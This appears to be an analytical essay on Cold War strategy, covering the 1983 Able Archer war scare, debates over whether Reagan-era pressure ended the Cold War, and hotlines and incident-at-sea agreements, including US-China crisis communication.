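Every autumn NATO rehearsed a war in Europe. The 1983 exercises included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American troops, according to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015). They ended with Able Archer, from 7 to 11 November, in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. In the script, Warsaw Pact forces had invaded the West and used chemical weapons.

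The 1983 exercise had new features. Staff tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and their messages moved imaginary forces step by step from normal readiness to general alert. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. This combination could look threatening to a Soviet planner, because Warsaw Pact exercises assumed that a NATO surprise attack would start from a large training manoeuvre.

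The Soviet reaction went well beyond the usual monitoring:

- Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.
- Flights other than intelligence missions stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep more aircraft available for combat.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.
- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in previous years.

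On 5 November, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, read that fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on alert since the evening of the 2nd. He thought this could mean at least 108 armed aircraft ready to take off within 30 minutes. His commander asked whether to raise the alert of real American forces. Perroots advised waiting because he had too little evidence.

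A month later he learned from a second report that the air army in Poland had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. In a 1989 memorandum, which the State Department's historians reprint in an *Editorial Note*, he wrote that he was "uncertain" what advice he would have given had he known this earlier. An American alert would have given Soviet commanders the sign they were looking for, and the two sides might then have escalated toward a war that no one in Moscow or Washington wanted.

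### What American analysts concluded in 1984

In December 1983 CIA analysts wrote that Moscow was playing up the danger of war to stop the missile deployments and divide the Western allies. They thought Soviet leaders' real worry was the military balance five to ten years ahead. A formal estimate in May 1984 was firmer, stating a strong belief that Soviet leaders saw no "genuine danger of imminent conflict", and an estimate in August repeated the judgement almost word for word.

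The analysts' best evidence was that only selected Soviet air units had gone on alert in November, with no sign of a general mobilisation. This is a sound argument that Moscow was not preparing for full-scale war. But American warning systems were designed to catch preparations in the last month or two before a war, and the analysts had assumed that units they knew nothing about were at normal readiness. In the May estimate, they also admitted that they had inadequate information about how the Soviets read NATO exercises, as Jones points out in *The 1983 War Scare* (2013). The analysts were therefore much surer of what Soviet leaders thought than their sources allowed.

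William Casey, the CIA director, sent Reagan a different view in June 1984. He distinguished bluster, which does its user little harm, from measures that hurt the side taking them. The Soviet army had stopped sending its trucks to help with the harvest, delayed the rotation of its troops and kept more submarines at sea. Casey thought the burden of these measures added "a dimension of genuineness" to the Soviet expressions of concern. The next day the main drafters of the May estimate suggested that Casey explain that he had not meant to warn of any immediate danger.

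Casey's test resembles the one Kydd applies to concessions. By that test, spending of this kind shows that Soviet leaders took the danger of war seriously over several years, which propaganda alone would not explain. It is weak evidence on whether they expected an attack in November 1983. The spending may also have had another motive. Replying to Perroots in 1989, two intelligence officials suggested that Andropov had promised the armed forces more resources in return for their support in his bid for power.

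### The advisory board and Miles

The advisory board reopened the matter after Perroots complained. It read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It also had evidence from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had spied for Britain and defected in 1985. The board concluded that key Soviet leaders had genuinely believed that the United States was seeking superiority that might lead to a surprise attack. It wrote that Washington might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

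The board was more careful about Able Archer. It had little doubt that the exercise worried the Soviets, but it found the depth of the worry "difficult to gauge". Some forces seemed to be preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike, but most showed no sign of mobilising. The board suggested that Moscow might have kept its preparations small and secret to avoid provoking the attack it feared. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because either a large or a small alert would count as evidence of fear.

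Miles went to the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, which the board could not use. An East German military summary set out Able Archer's script in advance and stated that the script did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. A Czechoslovak intelligence report covered the exercise in barely a page. The Stasi, the East German secret police, had a spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels who reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet specialists listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order.

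The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but when it met on 15 November, four days after Able Archer ended, it discussed only domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came before the Politburo. Former Soviet generals and diplomats have repeatedly said that they did not expect an attack. In May 1981 Andropov had warned the KGB of a possible first strike. Two months later he told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He may have exaggerated in May to spur his officers to act, or played down the danger in July to reassure an ally.

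This is the best evidence on the leadership, and it makes a planned Soviet first strike in November 1983 very unlikely. But the KGB's archives remain largely closed, and Moscow did not tell its allies everything. Andropov was in hospital, so the record of Politburo meetings may not show what he discussed with his defence minister. Retired officers also have reasons to deny that they panicked.

Memory is also unreliable on the American side. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told the advisory board that he did not remember hearing anything about Able Archer. In October 1989 he told a journalist that the White House had kept senior officials out of the exercise to avoid alarming Moscow. Twenty years later he recalled discussing the Soviet reaction with Reagan at the time.

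Miles is right that the story of Soviet leaders close to launching an attack comes mostly from Gordievsky, and no copy of the telegram Gordievsky described has turned up in the archives. But the evidence for the air alert came separately, from American interception of Soviet communications, and Gordievsky knew nothing about it.

The two sides also disagree about when the alert ended. Miles says it ended on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, which would be odd if Moscow feared that moment. But the American intelligence report on the air army in Poland dates the army's alert from 2 to 11 November. If those dates are right, the argument from timing fails. The State Department's historians concluded that the motives for the alert remain unclear.

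Most likely, Soviet leaders feared falling behind and being caught by surprise, and their commanders took precautions during an unusual exercise in a tense year. That would make 1983 more dangerous than the years around it, even if nobody in Moscow was considering an attack, because a wrong report or an American counter-alert could have led to escalation. The size of that added risk cannot be calculated from the archives.

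### Acting on a doubtful fear

The advisory board mainly criticised the analysts' method. It wanted them to estimate both the chance that each explanation was right and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts in 1983 thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that the Soviet fear was genuine, and that a provocative exercise would add half a percentage point to the chance of war if the fear was genuine and nothing if it was not. The exercise would then add 0.05 percentage points to the chance of war. If war counts as a loss of 10,000 units, the expected loss is 5 units. If making the exercise less alarming would lose 1 unit of training value, the change is worth making, even though the analysts think the fear is probably a sham.

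Similarly small changes were possible. Reagan, who was already planning to move towards negotiation, his vice-president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff took no part in Able Archer. Perroots later suggested moving the exercise away from 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Soviet aircraft normally stayed on the ground for the holiday, one reason the Americans took about a week to notice that the aircraft were standing by for war.

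## Whether pressure ended the Cold War

Two years after Able Archer, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev held their first summit in Geneva. By early 1989 the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and Moscow had agreed to scrap its intermediate-range missiles. At the end of 1991 the Soviet Union broke up. Advocates of cost imposition count this outcome as the strategy's greatest success, and much of their case for pressing other rivals rests on it.

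Accounts of the end of the Cold War often treat two events as one. The rivalry wound down between about 1987 and 1990, while the Soviet government still controlled its territory, and the state collapsed in 1991. Pressure could have done a lot to cause the first and very little to cause the second. The end of the rivalry matters more for judging the strategy, because Washington had obtained most of what it wanted by 1990.

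### The case for pressure

The argument that pressure ended the Cold War begins with the relative size of the two economies. Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, cites a CIA estimate that Soviet output peaked at 57 per cent of American output in 1970. Matching anything that cost the United States 1 per cent of its output therefore cost Moscow at least 1.75 per cent of its own. American defence spending then rose by nearly half between the fiscal years 1980 and 1985, according to *Learning the Right Lessons from the Cold War*, a National Interest essay that recommends similar methods against China. The essay quotes Reagan's memoirs, in which he recalled reading that the Soviet economy was near collapse and wondering how to speed this up.

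The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence plan, started a competition in computing, where the Soviet Union was far behind. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, in a passage that the blog Wiser Today (2008) reprints, argues that SDI was meant to hasten Soviet disintegration. Washington also armed the Afghans who were fighting the Soviet occupation and restricted sales of technology. The oil slump of 1986 then cut Soviet export earnings. On this account, Soviet leaders saw that they could not keep up and settled.

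Much of this is true. The Soviet economy was in trouble, the leaders knew it, and they made most of the concessions. It is far less clear that American measures in the 1980s added much to the trouble.

### The Soviet defence burden

The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the military took 12 to 14 per cent of Soviet gross national product in the early 1970s and 15 to 17 per cent in the early 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. The American figure was 6.7 per cent. Military spending on this scale damaged the Soviet civilian economy. CIA analysts calculated that weapons procurement absorbed more than a quarter of Soviet machinery output, including the precision tools and electronics that civilian industry needed most.

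But the burden grew mainly before Reagan took office. Soviet military spending rose by nearly half between 1965 and 1975, or about 4 per cent a year. Growth slowed to around 2 per cent a year from 1974, but the burden kept rising because the economy was slowing too. American military spending rose from about 5 per cent of output in 1980 to 6.7 per cent. Matching that increase would have taken roughly another 3 per cent of Soviet output. *The Embattled Soviet Economy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in 1989 the two agencies still put the Soviet share at 15 per cent or more, and that Soviet spending had grown by 3 per cent in 1988, about its usual rate. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein concluded in The Atlantic in 1994 that Soviet spending neither rose nor fell in response to American spending (passage reprinted on the blog One Salient Oversight, 2012).

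Some evidence suggests that Moscow did respond by spending more. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, by the historian Kyle Balzer, says Soviet defence budgets grew by 8 per cent a year in the early 1980s, four times the agencies' figure, and attributes this to air defence. According to History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?*, the Kremlin planned a 45 per cent increase in military spending late in 1984, which would be almost 8 per cent a year if spread over five years. Moscow may therefore have meant to respond, but the agencies' later estimates suggest that it largely didn't.

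All these figures are uncertain. The Soviet defence minister was still claiming in March 1989 that the military took 3 per cent of output, and in May Gorbachev admitted that it took 9 per cent. American analysts mostly counted tanks, ships and missiles and assigned prices to them, so their growth rates are probably more reliable than their totals.

Gorbachev announced large military cuts in 1988 and 1989, when American military spending was only a little below its peak. This weakens the argument that the American build-up worked by stopping Moscow from cutting, though budget figures can't rule it out. Soviet leaders had also tolerated the burden of military spending for a long time. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975) found that they had not acted as though cost was a major factor in military decisions, even when economic growth lagged.

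### The reply to missile defence

In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructs the Soviet response to SDI from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. The Soviets hardly responded at first. The commission that ran military industry met about 20 times in the third quarter of 1983, and none of the meetings dealt with the American plan. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist, then led a review which concluded that even prototypes of lasers and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Any American attempt to make the shield seem close therefore did not convince the Soviet scientists.

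The defence industry was keener, because it saw a chance to get money. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large programmes, one mostly for ground-based defences and the other for space weapons. The leaders made no commitment to deploy anything, and most of the projects were old, so this was not clearly the wasteful imitation that American planners might have hoped for. Skif, a laser weapon meant for use against satellites, dated from 1976. Most of the rest never got beyond paper research. Podvig thinks it unlikely that the package put any measurable strain on the economy.

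In October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the planned American missile shield, without copying it. Engineers proposed missiles that would finish their powered flight sooner, rotate so that lasers heated them less, and release better decoys. They also proposed simple weapons to destroy the shield's satellites. Most of these measures used proven technology and were fairly cheap, while the United States spent about $30 billion on SDI in its first decade. SDI failed Mahnken's test, which is that costs should be low for the side imposing them and high for the rival.

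Kataev's papers show what Moscow built and planned, but an archive of weapons programmes is a poor guide to whether SDI also shook Gorbachev's confidence in the Soviet system.

The Soviet countermeasures outlasted the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers tested a gliding warhead in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to new American missile defences. In *Red Glare*, Long (2018) traces the nuclear-powered cruise missile and underwater drone that Vladimir Putin unveiled in 2018 to ideas Soviet leaders considered in the early 1980s.

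### What Soviet leaders feared

The best evidence for the advocates of pressure concerns nuclear forces. *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), by Brendan Green and Austin Long, examines how Soviet leaders saw the nuclear balance late in the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the idea that each side could always destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, so extra weapons gave no advantage. Green and Long found that Soviet leaders were not confident that this would last.

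According to Long, treaties capped the number of launchers, so the United States competed on quality, with more accurate warheads and better means of finding submarines and mobile missiles. Soviet forces were more vulnerable to these improvements because about three-quarters of their strategic warheads were on land-based missiles. Some Soviet calculations suggested that after an American first strike in the mid-1990s, the Soviet Union might be able to hit only 100 targets in the United States. A modest missile defence would have halved that number, and a very good one would have cut it to fewer than ten. In 1981, Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the Americans wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without a war.

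Rorotoko's *The Cold War* (2026), a collection of scholars' views, includes the argument that Moscow was under no compulsion because it had reached rough military parity by the early 1970s. Soviet leaders could have as many missiles as the United States and still expect to lose the ability to use them, which partly answers this argument. It is harder to answer the collection's point that the Soviet Union took over eastern Europe when only the United States had nuclear weapons, so weakness had not made it yield before. Logan's *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (2022) also found that leaders on both sides judged the balance inconsistently and subjectively.

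The order of events also counts against the view that pressure ended the Cold War. Soviet fear of American superiority was strong in 1983, when Moscow walked out of arms talks, sent more missiles to eastern Europe and moved submarines closer to the American coast. Moscow made its large concessions in 1987, after Soviet engineers had persuaded the leadership that the country could defeat an American missile shield cheaply. Fear may explain why Gorbachev wanted an agreement, but he felt safer by the time he signed one.

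### Afghanistan, technology and oil

American aid to the Afghan resistance grew from tens of millions of dollars in 1980 to about $630 million in 1987, and Saudi Arabia roughly matched it. The war killed about 15,000 Soviet soldiers. Soviet prime minister Nikolai Ryzhkov put its cost at about 5 billion roubles a year, a serious but hardly ruinous 6.5 per cent of the 77 billion that Gorbachev admitted to spending on defence.

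The war in Afghanistan did the Soviet Union more political than economic damage. Gorbachev told the Politburo in October 1985 that the country needed to get out, and he publicly called the war a "bleeding wound" in February 1986. The guerrillas did not fire their first American Stinger anti-aircraft missiles until that September, so the Stingers, which usually get the credit for the Soviet withdrawal, can't have prompted his decision. Years of earlier aid to the guerrillas had helped make the war unwinnable, though, and Afghanistan is the clearest case of pressure contributing to a retreat.

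Trade controls had more gaps. In 1982 Reagan tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts. He lifted the sanctions that November, and Siberian gas was reaching western Europe by 1984. In 1981 he had also ended Jimmy Carter's grain embargo because it hurt American farmers.

Cheap oil probably did more harm to the Soviet economy than any of the deliberate measures. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms after the collapse, put the loss at about $20 billion a year. Peter Schweizer argues in *Victory* (1994) that the Reagan administration encouraged Saudi Arabia to flood the market. But the Saudis had cut their output from about 10 million barrels a day to under 3 million to prop up the price while others sold more. They had good reason to stop, so it's hard to attribute the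 price fall to American policy.

### What each explanation predicts

Other explanations of the Soviet retreat leave less room for pressure, and they can be compared by when each expects Moscow to change course.

| Explanation | When Soviet policy should change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American pressure | During the build-up of 1981–85 or soon after | Moscow left arms talks in 1983 and made its main concessions from 1987 |
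| Economic stagnation | Once leaders understood the decline, whoever they were | The Politburo was worried by 1980 and stayed out of Poland in 1981, but fought on in Afghanistan |
| Gorbachev's ideas | After he took power in March 1985 | Large changes in 1986–89 |
| Western reassurance | After Washington changed its tone in 1984 | Moscow agreed that November to resume talks, and trust grew with the summits |
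| Nationalism | After Moscow loosened its control | Mass movements in the republics from 1988, break-up in 1991 |

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth make the strongest case that economic stagnation ended the Cold War. Trachtenberg describes their account as saying that Soviet growth worsened sharply in the mid-1970s and that leaders recognized how bad things were in the early 1980s. Mark Kramer, a historian of the Soviet bloc, objected that Politburo transcripts from 1980 were already full of anxiety about relative power, yet none of the three leaders before Gorbachev would have considered his reforms. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that policy had started to shift before 1985, since the old leaders had capped military growth and ruled out invading Poland.

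Trachtenberg thinks Poland supports them. On 10 December 1981 Andropov told the Politburo that Soviet troops would not go in "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity", and no one disagreed. Andropov's reason helps the advocates of pressure, because he said that the West might respond with "very burdensome" sanctions and that the Soviet Union had to look after itself first. The prospect of economic costs restrained Moscow at a critical moment, but this was deterrence rather than cost imposition.

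Economic stagnation would have made any Soviet leader after 1980 want to spend less abroad, but Gorbachev's ideas explain how far he went. Andropov faced the same economy and fiercer American pressure, and he chose to match the Americans. Neither stagnation nor American pressure required Moscow to let the East German government fall in 1989. Nationalism mattered mostly afterwards. In December 1991 more than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and what was left of the union dissolved within weeks. American pressure had very little to do with that, as President George H. W. Bush had gone to Kyiv in August and warned against "suicidal nationalism".

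### Pressure and negotiation together

Reagan's government never relied on pressure alone, even in its written policy. On 17 January 1983 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 75, a secret White House policy statement titled *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983). Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian who had worked on Reagan's staff, drafted it, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. The directive called for resisting Soviet expansion, pressing for change inside the Soviet Union, and negotiating to settle disputes "on the basis of strict reciprocity".

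Officials were to make clear that bad conduct would cost Moscow more than it gained, and that real restraint could bring important benefits. The policy combined coercion with cost imposition. In Afghanistan, for example, Washington would keep Soviet costs high while the occupation continued and promote a negotiated withdrawal. Reagan's advisers expected no quick breakthrough, and they said they were not planning an "open-ended, sterile confrontation".

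Negotiation came last of the three, and on hard terms. The United States was not to "take the first step", and a summit without changed Soviet behaviour was not to count as progress. The text may also understate the pressure, since Pipes later wrote that Reagan had points about economic warfare removed in case they leaked. Some officials had no faith in talks. Wittner recounts in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, told the press he did not believe the two sides could settle their differences by treaty and then rely on compliance.

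The two sides kept talking about nuclear weapons until November 1983, when NATO began deploying its new missiles and the Soviet delegation left. In February 1983 Reagan had privately asked the Soviet ambassador to help a group of Pentecostal Christians who had taken refuge in the American embassy in Moscow. The Soviet government let them emigrate within months, and Reagan kept his promise not to boast about it.

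On 16 January 1984, two months after Able Archer, Reagan gave a televised speech on relations with Moscow. He said that deterrence was "not the beginning and end" of his policy, and proposed that the two countries work to reduce arms, calm regional wars and build better contacts. He imagined an ordinary Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and finding they all wanted much the same things. He also said that America could now negotiate because it had recovered its strength.

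Moscow was not receptive to this at first, and it boycotted the Los Angeles Olympics that summer. In September, however, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited the White House, and in November the two governments agreed to resume arms talks. Konstantin Chernenko still led the Soviet Union, so the agreement was not Gorbachev's doing. Podvig shows that Washington secured it by accepting Moscow's demand that the new talks cover weapons in space. Reagan and Gorbachev held four summits between November 1985 and June 1988.

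Reagan's admirers say that pressure made these agreements possible, and on missiles in Europe they have a good argument. In 1981 he offered to cancel the planned American missiles if Moscow scrapped its own, and Moscow refused. In 1987, with the American missiles in place, it accepted very similar terms. Moscow would have had little reason to give up missiles if NATO had nothing to give up in return. At Reykjavik, Reagan also refused to limit SDI, and a few months later Gorbachev stopped insisting that he do so.

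Others think agreement came only when Washington eased off. In *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), the historian Melvyn Leffler argues Reagan helped win the Cold War by trying to end it, and that his empathy and willingness to learn counted for more than his military build-up. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, said meetings with American generals in the late 1980s had changed his distrustful view of the United States, according to a Pentagon document summarised by The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records.

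Washington softened its words much more than its actions, which is a problem for this reading. It sent Stinger missiles to Afghanistan in 1986, increased aid to the guerrillas in 1987 and kept SDI. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) goes further and treats the arms talks as a form of competition. In this account, Reagan and Bush used the language of stability to win cuts in the heavy land-based missiles that Moscow relied on, while leaving their own best technology largely unrestricted. Moscow signed anyway, so a lopsided negotiation can still end a confrontation.

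Podvig's documents show how talks and pressure affected the argument inside Moscow. In 1985, when arms talks had only just restarted, political leaders who disliked the defence industry's plans had no alternative to offer, and SDI helped the industry get its plans approved. After Reykjavik, the same leaders had a stronger case against the space weapons, which they saw as an obstacle to an agreement. In February 1987 they cancelled the weapons-related experiments on the first Skif spacecraft. A software fault kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit that May, and work on the project had stopped by September.

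The early 1980s are a fair test of pressure with little progress in negotiations, and they produced counter-deployments and a war scare. There is no equally good test of reassurance without pressure. The relaxed relations of the 1970s come closest, and they ended with new Soviet missiles in Europe and the invasion of Afghanistan. Combining pressure and reassurance worked better than either alone, but Gorbachev led the Soviet Union from 1985, and that may explain much of its success.

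### What the Afghan war cost later

The United States spent about $3 billion on the Afghan resistance, perhaps $7 billion in 2021 prices. It lost no soldiers, but roughly a million Afghans died in the war. The CIA sent the weapons through Pakistan's military intelligence service, which chose who received them and favoured radical Islamists. Two of the commanders it backed, Gulbuddin Hekmatyar and Jalaluddin Haqqani, later led or founded groups that fought American troops.

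Washington needed Pakistan's help, so it also waived sanctions on Pakistan while that country was developing nuclear weapons. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in the programme, later sold uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

American aid to the guerrillas stopped at the end of 1991. Their factions fought one another, and the Taliban took Kabul in 1996 and sheltered Osama bin Laden, who had founded al-Qaeda in 1988 among Arab volunteers who had come for the war. There is no good evidence that the CIA paid or armed him, and the volunteers had their own sources of money. But al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. The American war that followed in Afghanistan lasted 20 years and killed about 2,460 American service members. Brown University estimates that it cost about $2.3 trillion.

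Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without the aid, since the Soviet invasion had already wrecked the country and drawn in foreign fighters. But the aid could change the balance of costs and benefits without being the main cause. If it raised the chance of the later war by 1 percentage point, the expected cost was $23 billion, about three times what Washington spent on the aid.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, helped to start American aid to the Afghan rebels. Asked in 1998 whether he regretted it, he said that the collapse of the Soviet empire mattered more than the Taliban. Even after the September 11 attacks, that answer is defensible if the aid did much to bring about the collapse. But the war took up a modest share of Moscow's defence spending, and the Soviet Union lasted almost three years after its troops left Afghanistan.

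## Hotlines, incident rules and crisis talks

By the time Reagan and Gorbachev first met, their governments had already agreed, while competing hard, to a direct line between leaders, a duty to report nuclear accidents and rules for warships that met at sea. These agreements were much easier to accept than arms control because they did not limit either side's weapons programmes. Even Reagan's administration, which distrusted many treaties, signed two more agreements of this kind.

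Crisis channels are agreed lines or procedures for contact when an incident occurs. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as giving notice of an exercise, that make intentions easier to read without limiting forces. Supporters argue that both reduce the risk of accidental war while requiring the side applying pressure to give up almost nothing. The Cold War record gives that argument fair support, but the record between the United States and China gives it much less.

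### A line between leaders

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode Nikita Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement. Before they could answer, a second message arrived with harder terms. Khrushchev had his final acceptance read out on Moscow radio because that was quicker than using the embassy. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline by teleprinter, so each leader wrote in his own language and had time to think before replying.

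On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. The US Navy sent carrier aircraft to help. Soviet ships were watching the American fleet and could have mistaken the aircraft for an attack on Egypt, which Moscow backed. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the aircraft had been sent.

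A government planning to bomb Egypt could have sent Johnson's message just as easily, so by Kydd's test it proves little. But Moscow could soon check it by watching where the aircraft went, and a hotline helps most when it is used to explain something the other side can already see.

The United States also used the hotline during the 1973 Middle East war, according to an essay on confidence-building measures on the defence website War on the Rocks (2026). Late in the war, Leonid Brezhnev threatened to send Soviet troops to Egypt on his own. Washington put its forces around the world on higher alert and let Moscow discover this for itself. Henry Kissinger, who ran the response, wanted the alert to alarm Soviet leaders, and a reassuring message would have undercut that aim.

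### Notice of accidents and launches

Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They also promised to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and the detection could create a risk of nuclear war. A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area for every launch of a long-range ballistic missile.

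Advance notice of test launches reduces the number of unexplained launches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radar crews see 100 launches a year that might be the start of an attack, and all are tests. If notices explain 98 of them, only two remain unexplained. Each of those two is more alarming than it would have been before, because crews now expect notice of a harmless launch.

In January 1995 Norway told Russia that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and officers activated the briefcase from which Boris Yeltsin could have ordered a nuclear strike. Governments can also fail to report an incident because it is embarrassing. The 1971 agreement arguably covered Petrov's false alarm in September 1983, yet nothing published suggests that Moscow reported it. A report would have revealed to Washington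 that the new Soviet warning satellites were unreliable.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry, where staff could exchange notices without involving a president. According to War on the Rocks, the centres began handling cyber crises as well in 2013, and Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

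The 1975 Helsinki Final Act applied the same idea to armies in Europe and called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops. Later agreements, most recently the Vienna Document of 2011, added inspections and a procedure for asking a neighbour to explain unusual activity. Ukraine used that procedure in February 2022 to ask about the Russian forces on its border, and Russia did not answer. Such rules can't stop a government that has chosen war, but a refusal to follow them gives other states useful warning.

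### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships routinely shadowed, blocked and harassed one another. The USS Walker collided with two Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on successive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier.

The US and Soviet navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 largely between themselves. Ships must not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and aircraft must not simulate attacks on them. A ship shadowing another must keep a safe distance and use agreed signals to show what it is about to do. Naval officers from both sides meet every year to go through complaints.

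The figures usually cited fall from more than 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. The Soviet navy was sending more ships to distant waters over this period, so fewer encounters probably don't explain the drop. Better relations in the 1970s may explain some of it, but relations were bad again by 1983. The counts depend on what American officers chose to report, but they are still the best numerical evidence that limiting measures reduce dangerous incidents.

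The rules suited both sides because their large navies sailed close to each other and either could lose ships. They worked less well when the two sides disagreed about whether a ship had any right to be there. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. The two governments settled the legal question the following year.

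### From the 2001 collision to the balloon

The United States and China have copied many of these arrangements. *Risky Competition* (2022), by the conflict-prevention organisation International Crisis Group, lists a presidential hotline (1998), regular meetings on maritime safety (since 1998), a telephone link between the defence ministries (2008) and rules of behaviour for encounters (2014), which are not legally binding.

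On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane off the southern Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. The presidential hotline had existed for three years, but China delayed contact and then refused it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*. Both governments took public positions before they knew the facts, which made private compromise harder.

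Washington eventually sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for entering Chinese airspace without verbal clearance, but it did not apologise for the collision. China released the crew after 11 days and returned the aircraft after three months. International Crisis Group notes that neither side insisted on settling who was at fault.

In the autumn of 2020 the link between the American and Chinese defence ministries worked. Rumours spread in Beijing that Donald Trump would attack Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, to help his re-election. A former Pentagon official told International Crisis Group that Chinese anxieties "had gone off the rails" by mid-October. American officials told their counterparts directly that no attack was coming. By the end of October a Chinese defence spokesperson had publicly denied the reports.

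After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled calls between regional commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. It also suspended cooperation on matters such as drugs and climate change. It did not formally close the telephone link between the defence ministries. But on 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, defence secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and Beijing declined. China's defence ministry said that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere.

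Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, said in 2023 that Beijing had turned down multiple invitations to talk, according to the South China Morning Post's *Substantive talks between US, Chinese militaries must resume, Pentagon official says*. The two sides restored contact after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California that November. The Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* records a video call between the two military chiefs on 21 December. The defence policy talks, last held in September 2021, resumed at the Pentagon in January 2024. Officers later met in the Chinese port of Qingdao to discuss safety at sea and in the air, as Sim reported in *China, US militaries hold fresh talks to manage risks*.

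### Why a line goes unused

Part of the reason is how China is governed. The leadership tightly controls all contact with the United States, so an officer who picks up the phone may not be allowed to say anything until senior leaders have met. The Chinese defence minister also has less authority over operations than his American counterpart, so a call to him may not reach the people making decisions.

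Silence can also be deliberate. By refusing Austin's call, China showed anger over the downed balloon without any military loss. A government may also keep quiet because it doesn't yet know what its own forces did and fears having to correct itself later.

Beijing also gains something from American uncertainty. International Crisis Group found that Washington wants safer encounters so that its forces can operate more predictably near China, while Beijing avoids giving them too much clarity because it wants them to leave. This resembles Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". The risk of a collision discourages American patrols, and clear rules would reduce that risk.

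Two sides can misunderstand each other even when a hotline call is answered. In a 2020 exercise that International Crisis Group describes, American and Chinese experts simulated a crisis in which Chinese forces had accidentally shot down an American aircraft during a live-fire drill. The Chinese team assumed the Americans knew it was an accident, so it didn't mention this in the first call. The Americans took the lack of detail as a sign that China was hiding something and wondered whether the attack had been deliberate. They learned that it was an accident only when they asked directly.

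The 2020 scare and the 2023 balloon incident suggest that Beijing will talk when it is afraid. In 2020 it wanted to know what the Americans were planning, whereas in 2023 it already knew what had happened to its balloon and wanted to show displeasure. A hotline that works only when the rival is afraid is still worth having, because a misreading is most likely to start a war at those times.

### Seat belts for a speeding driver

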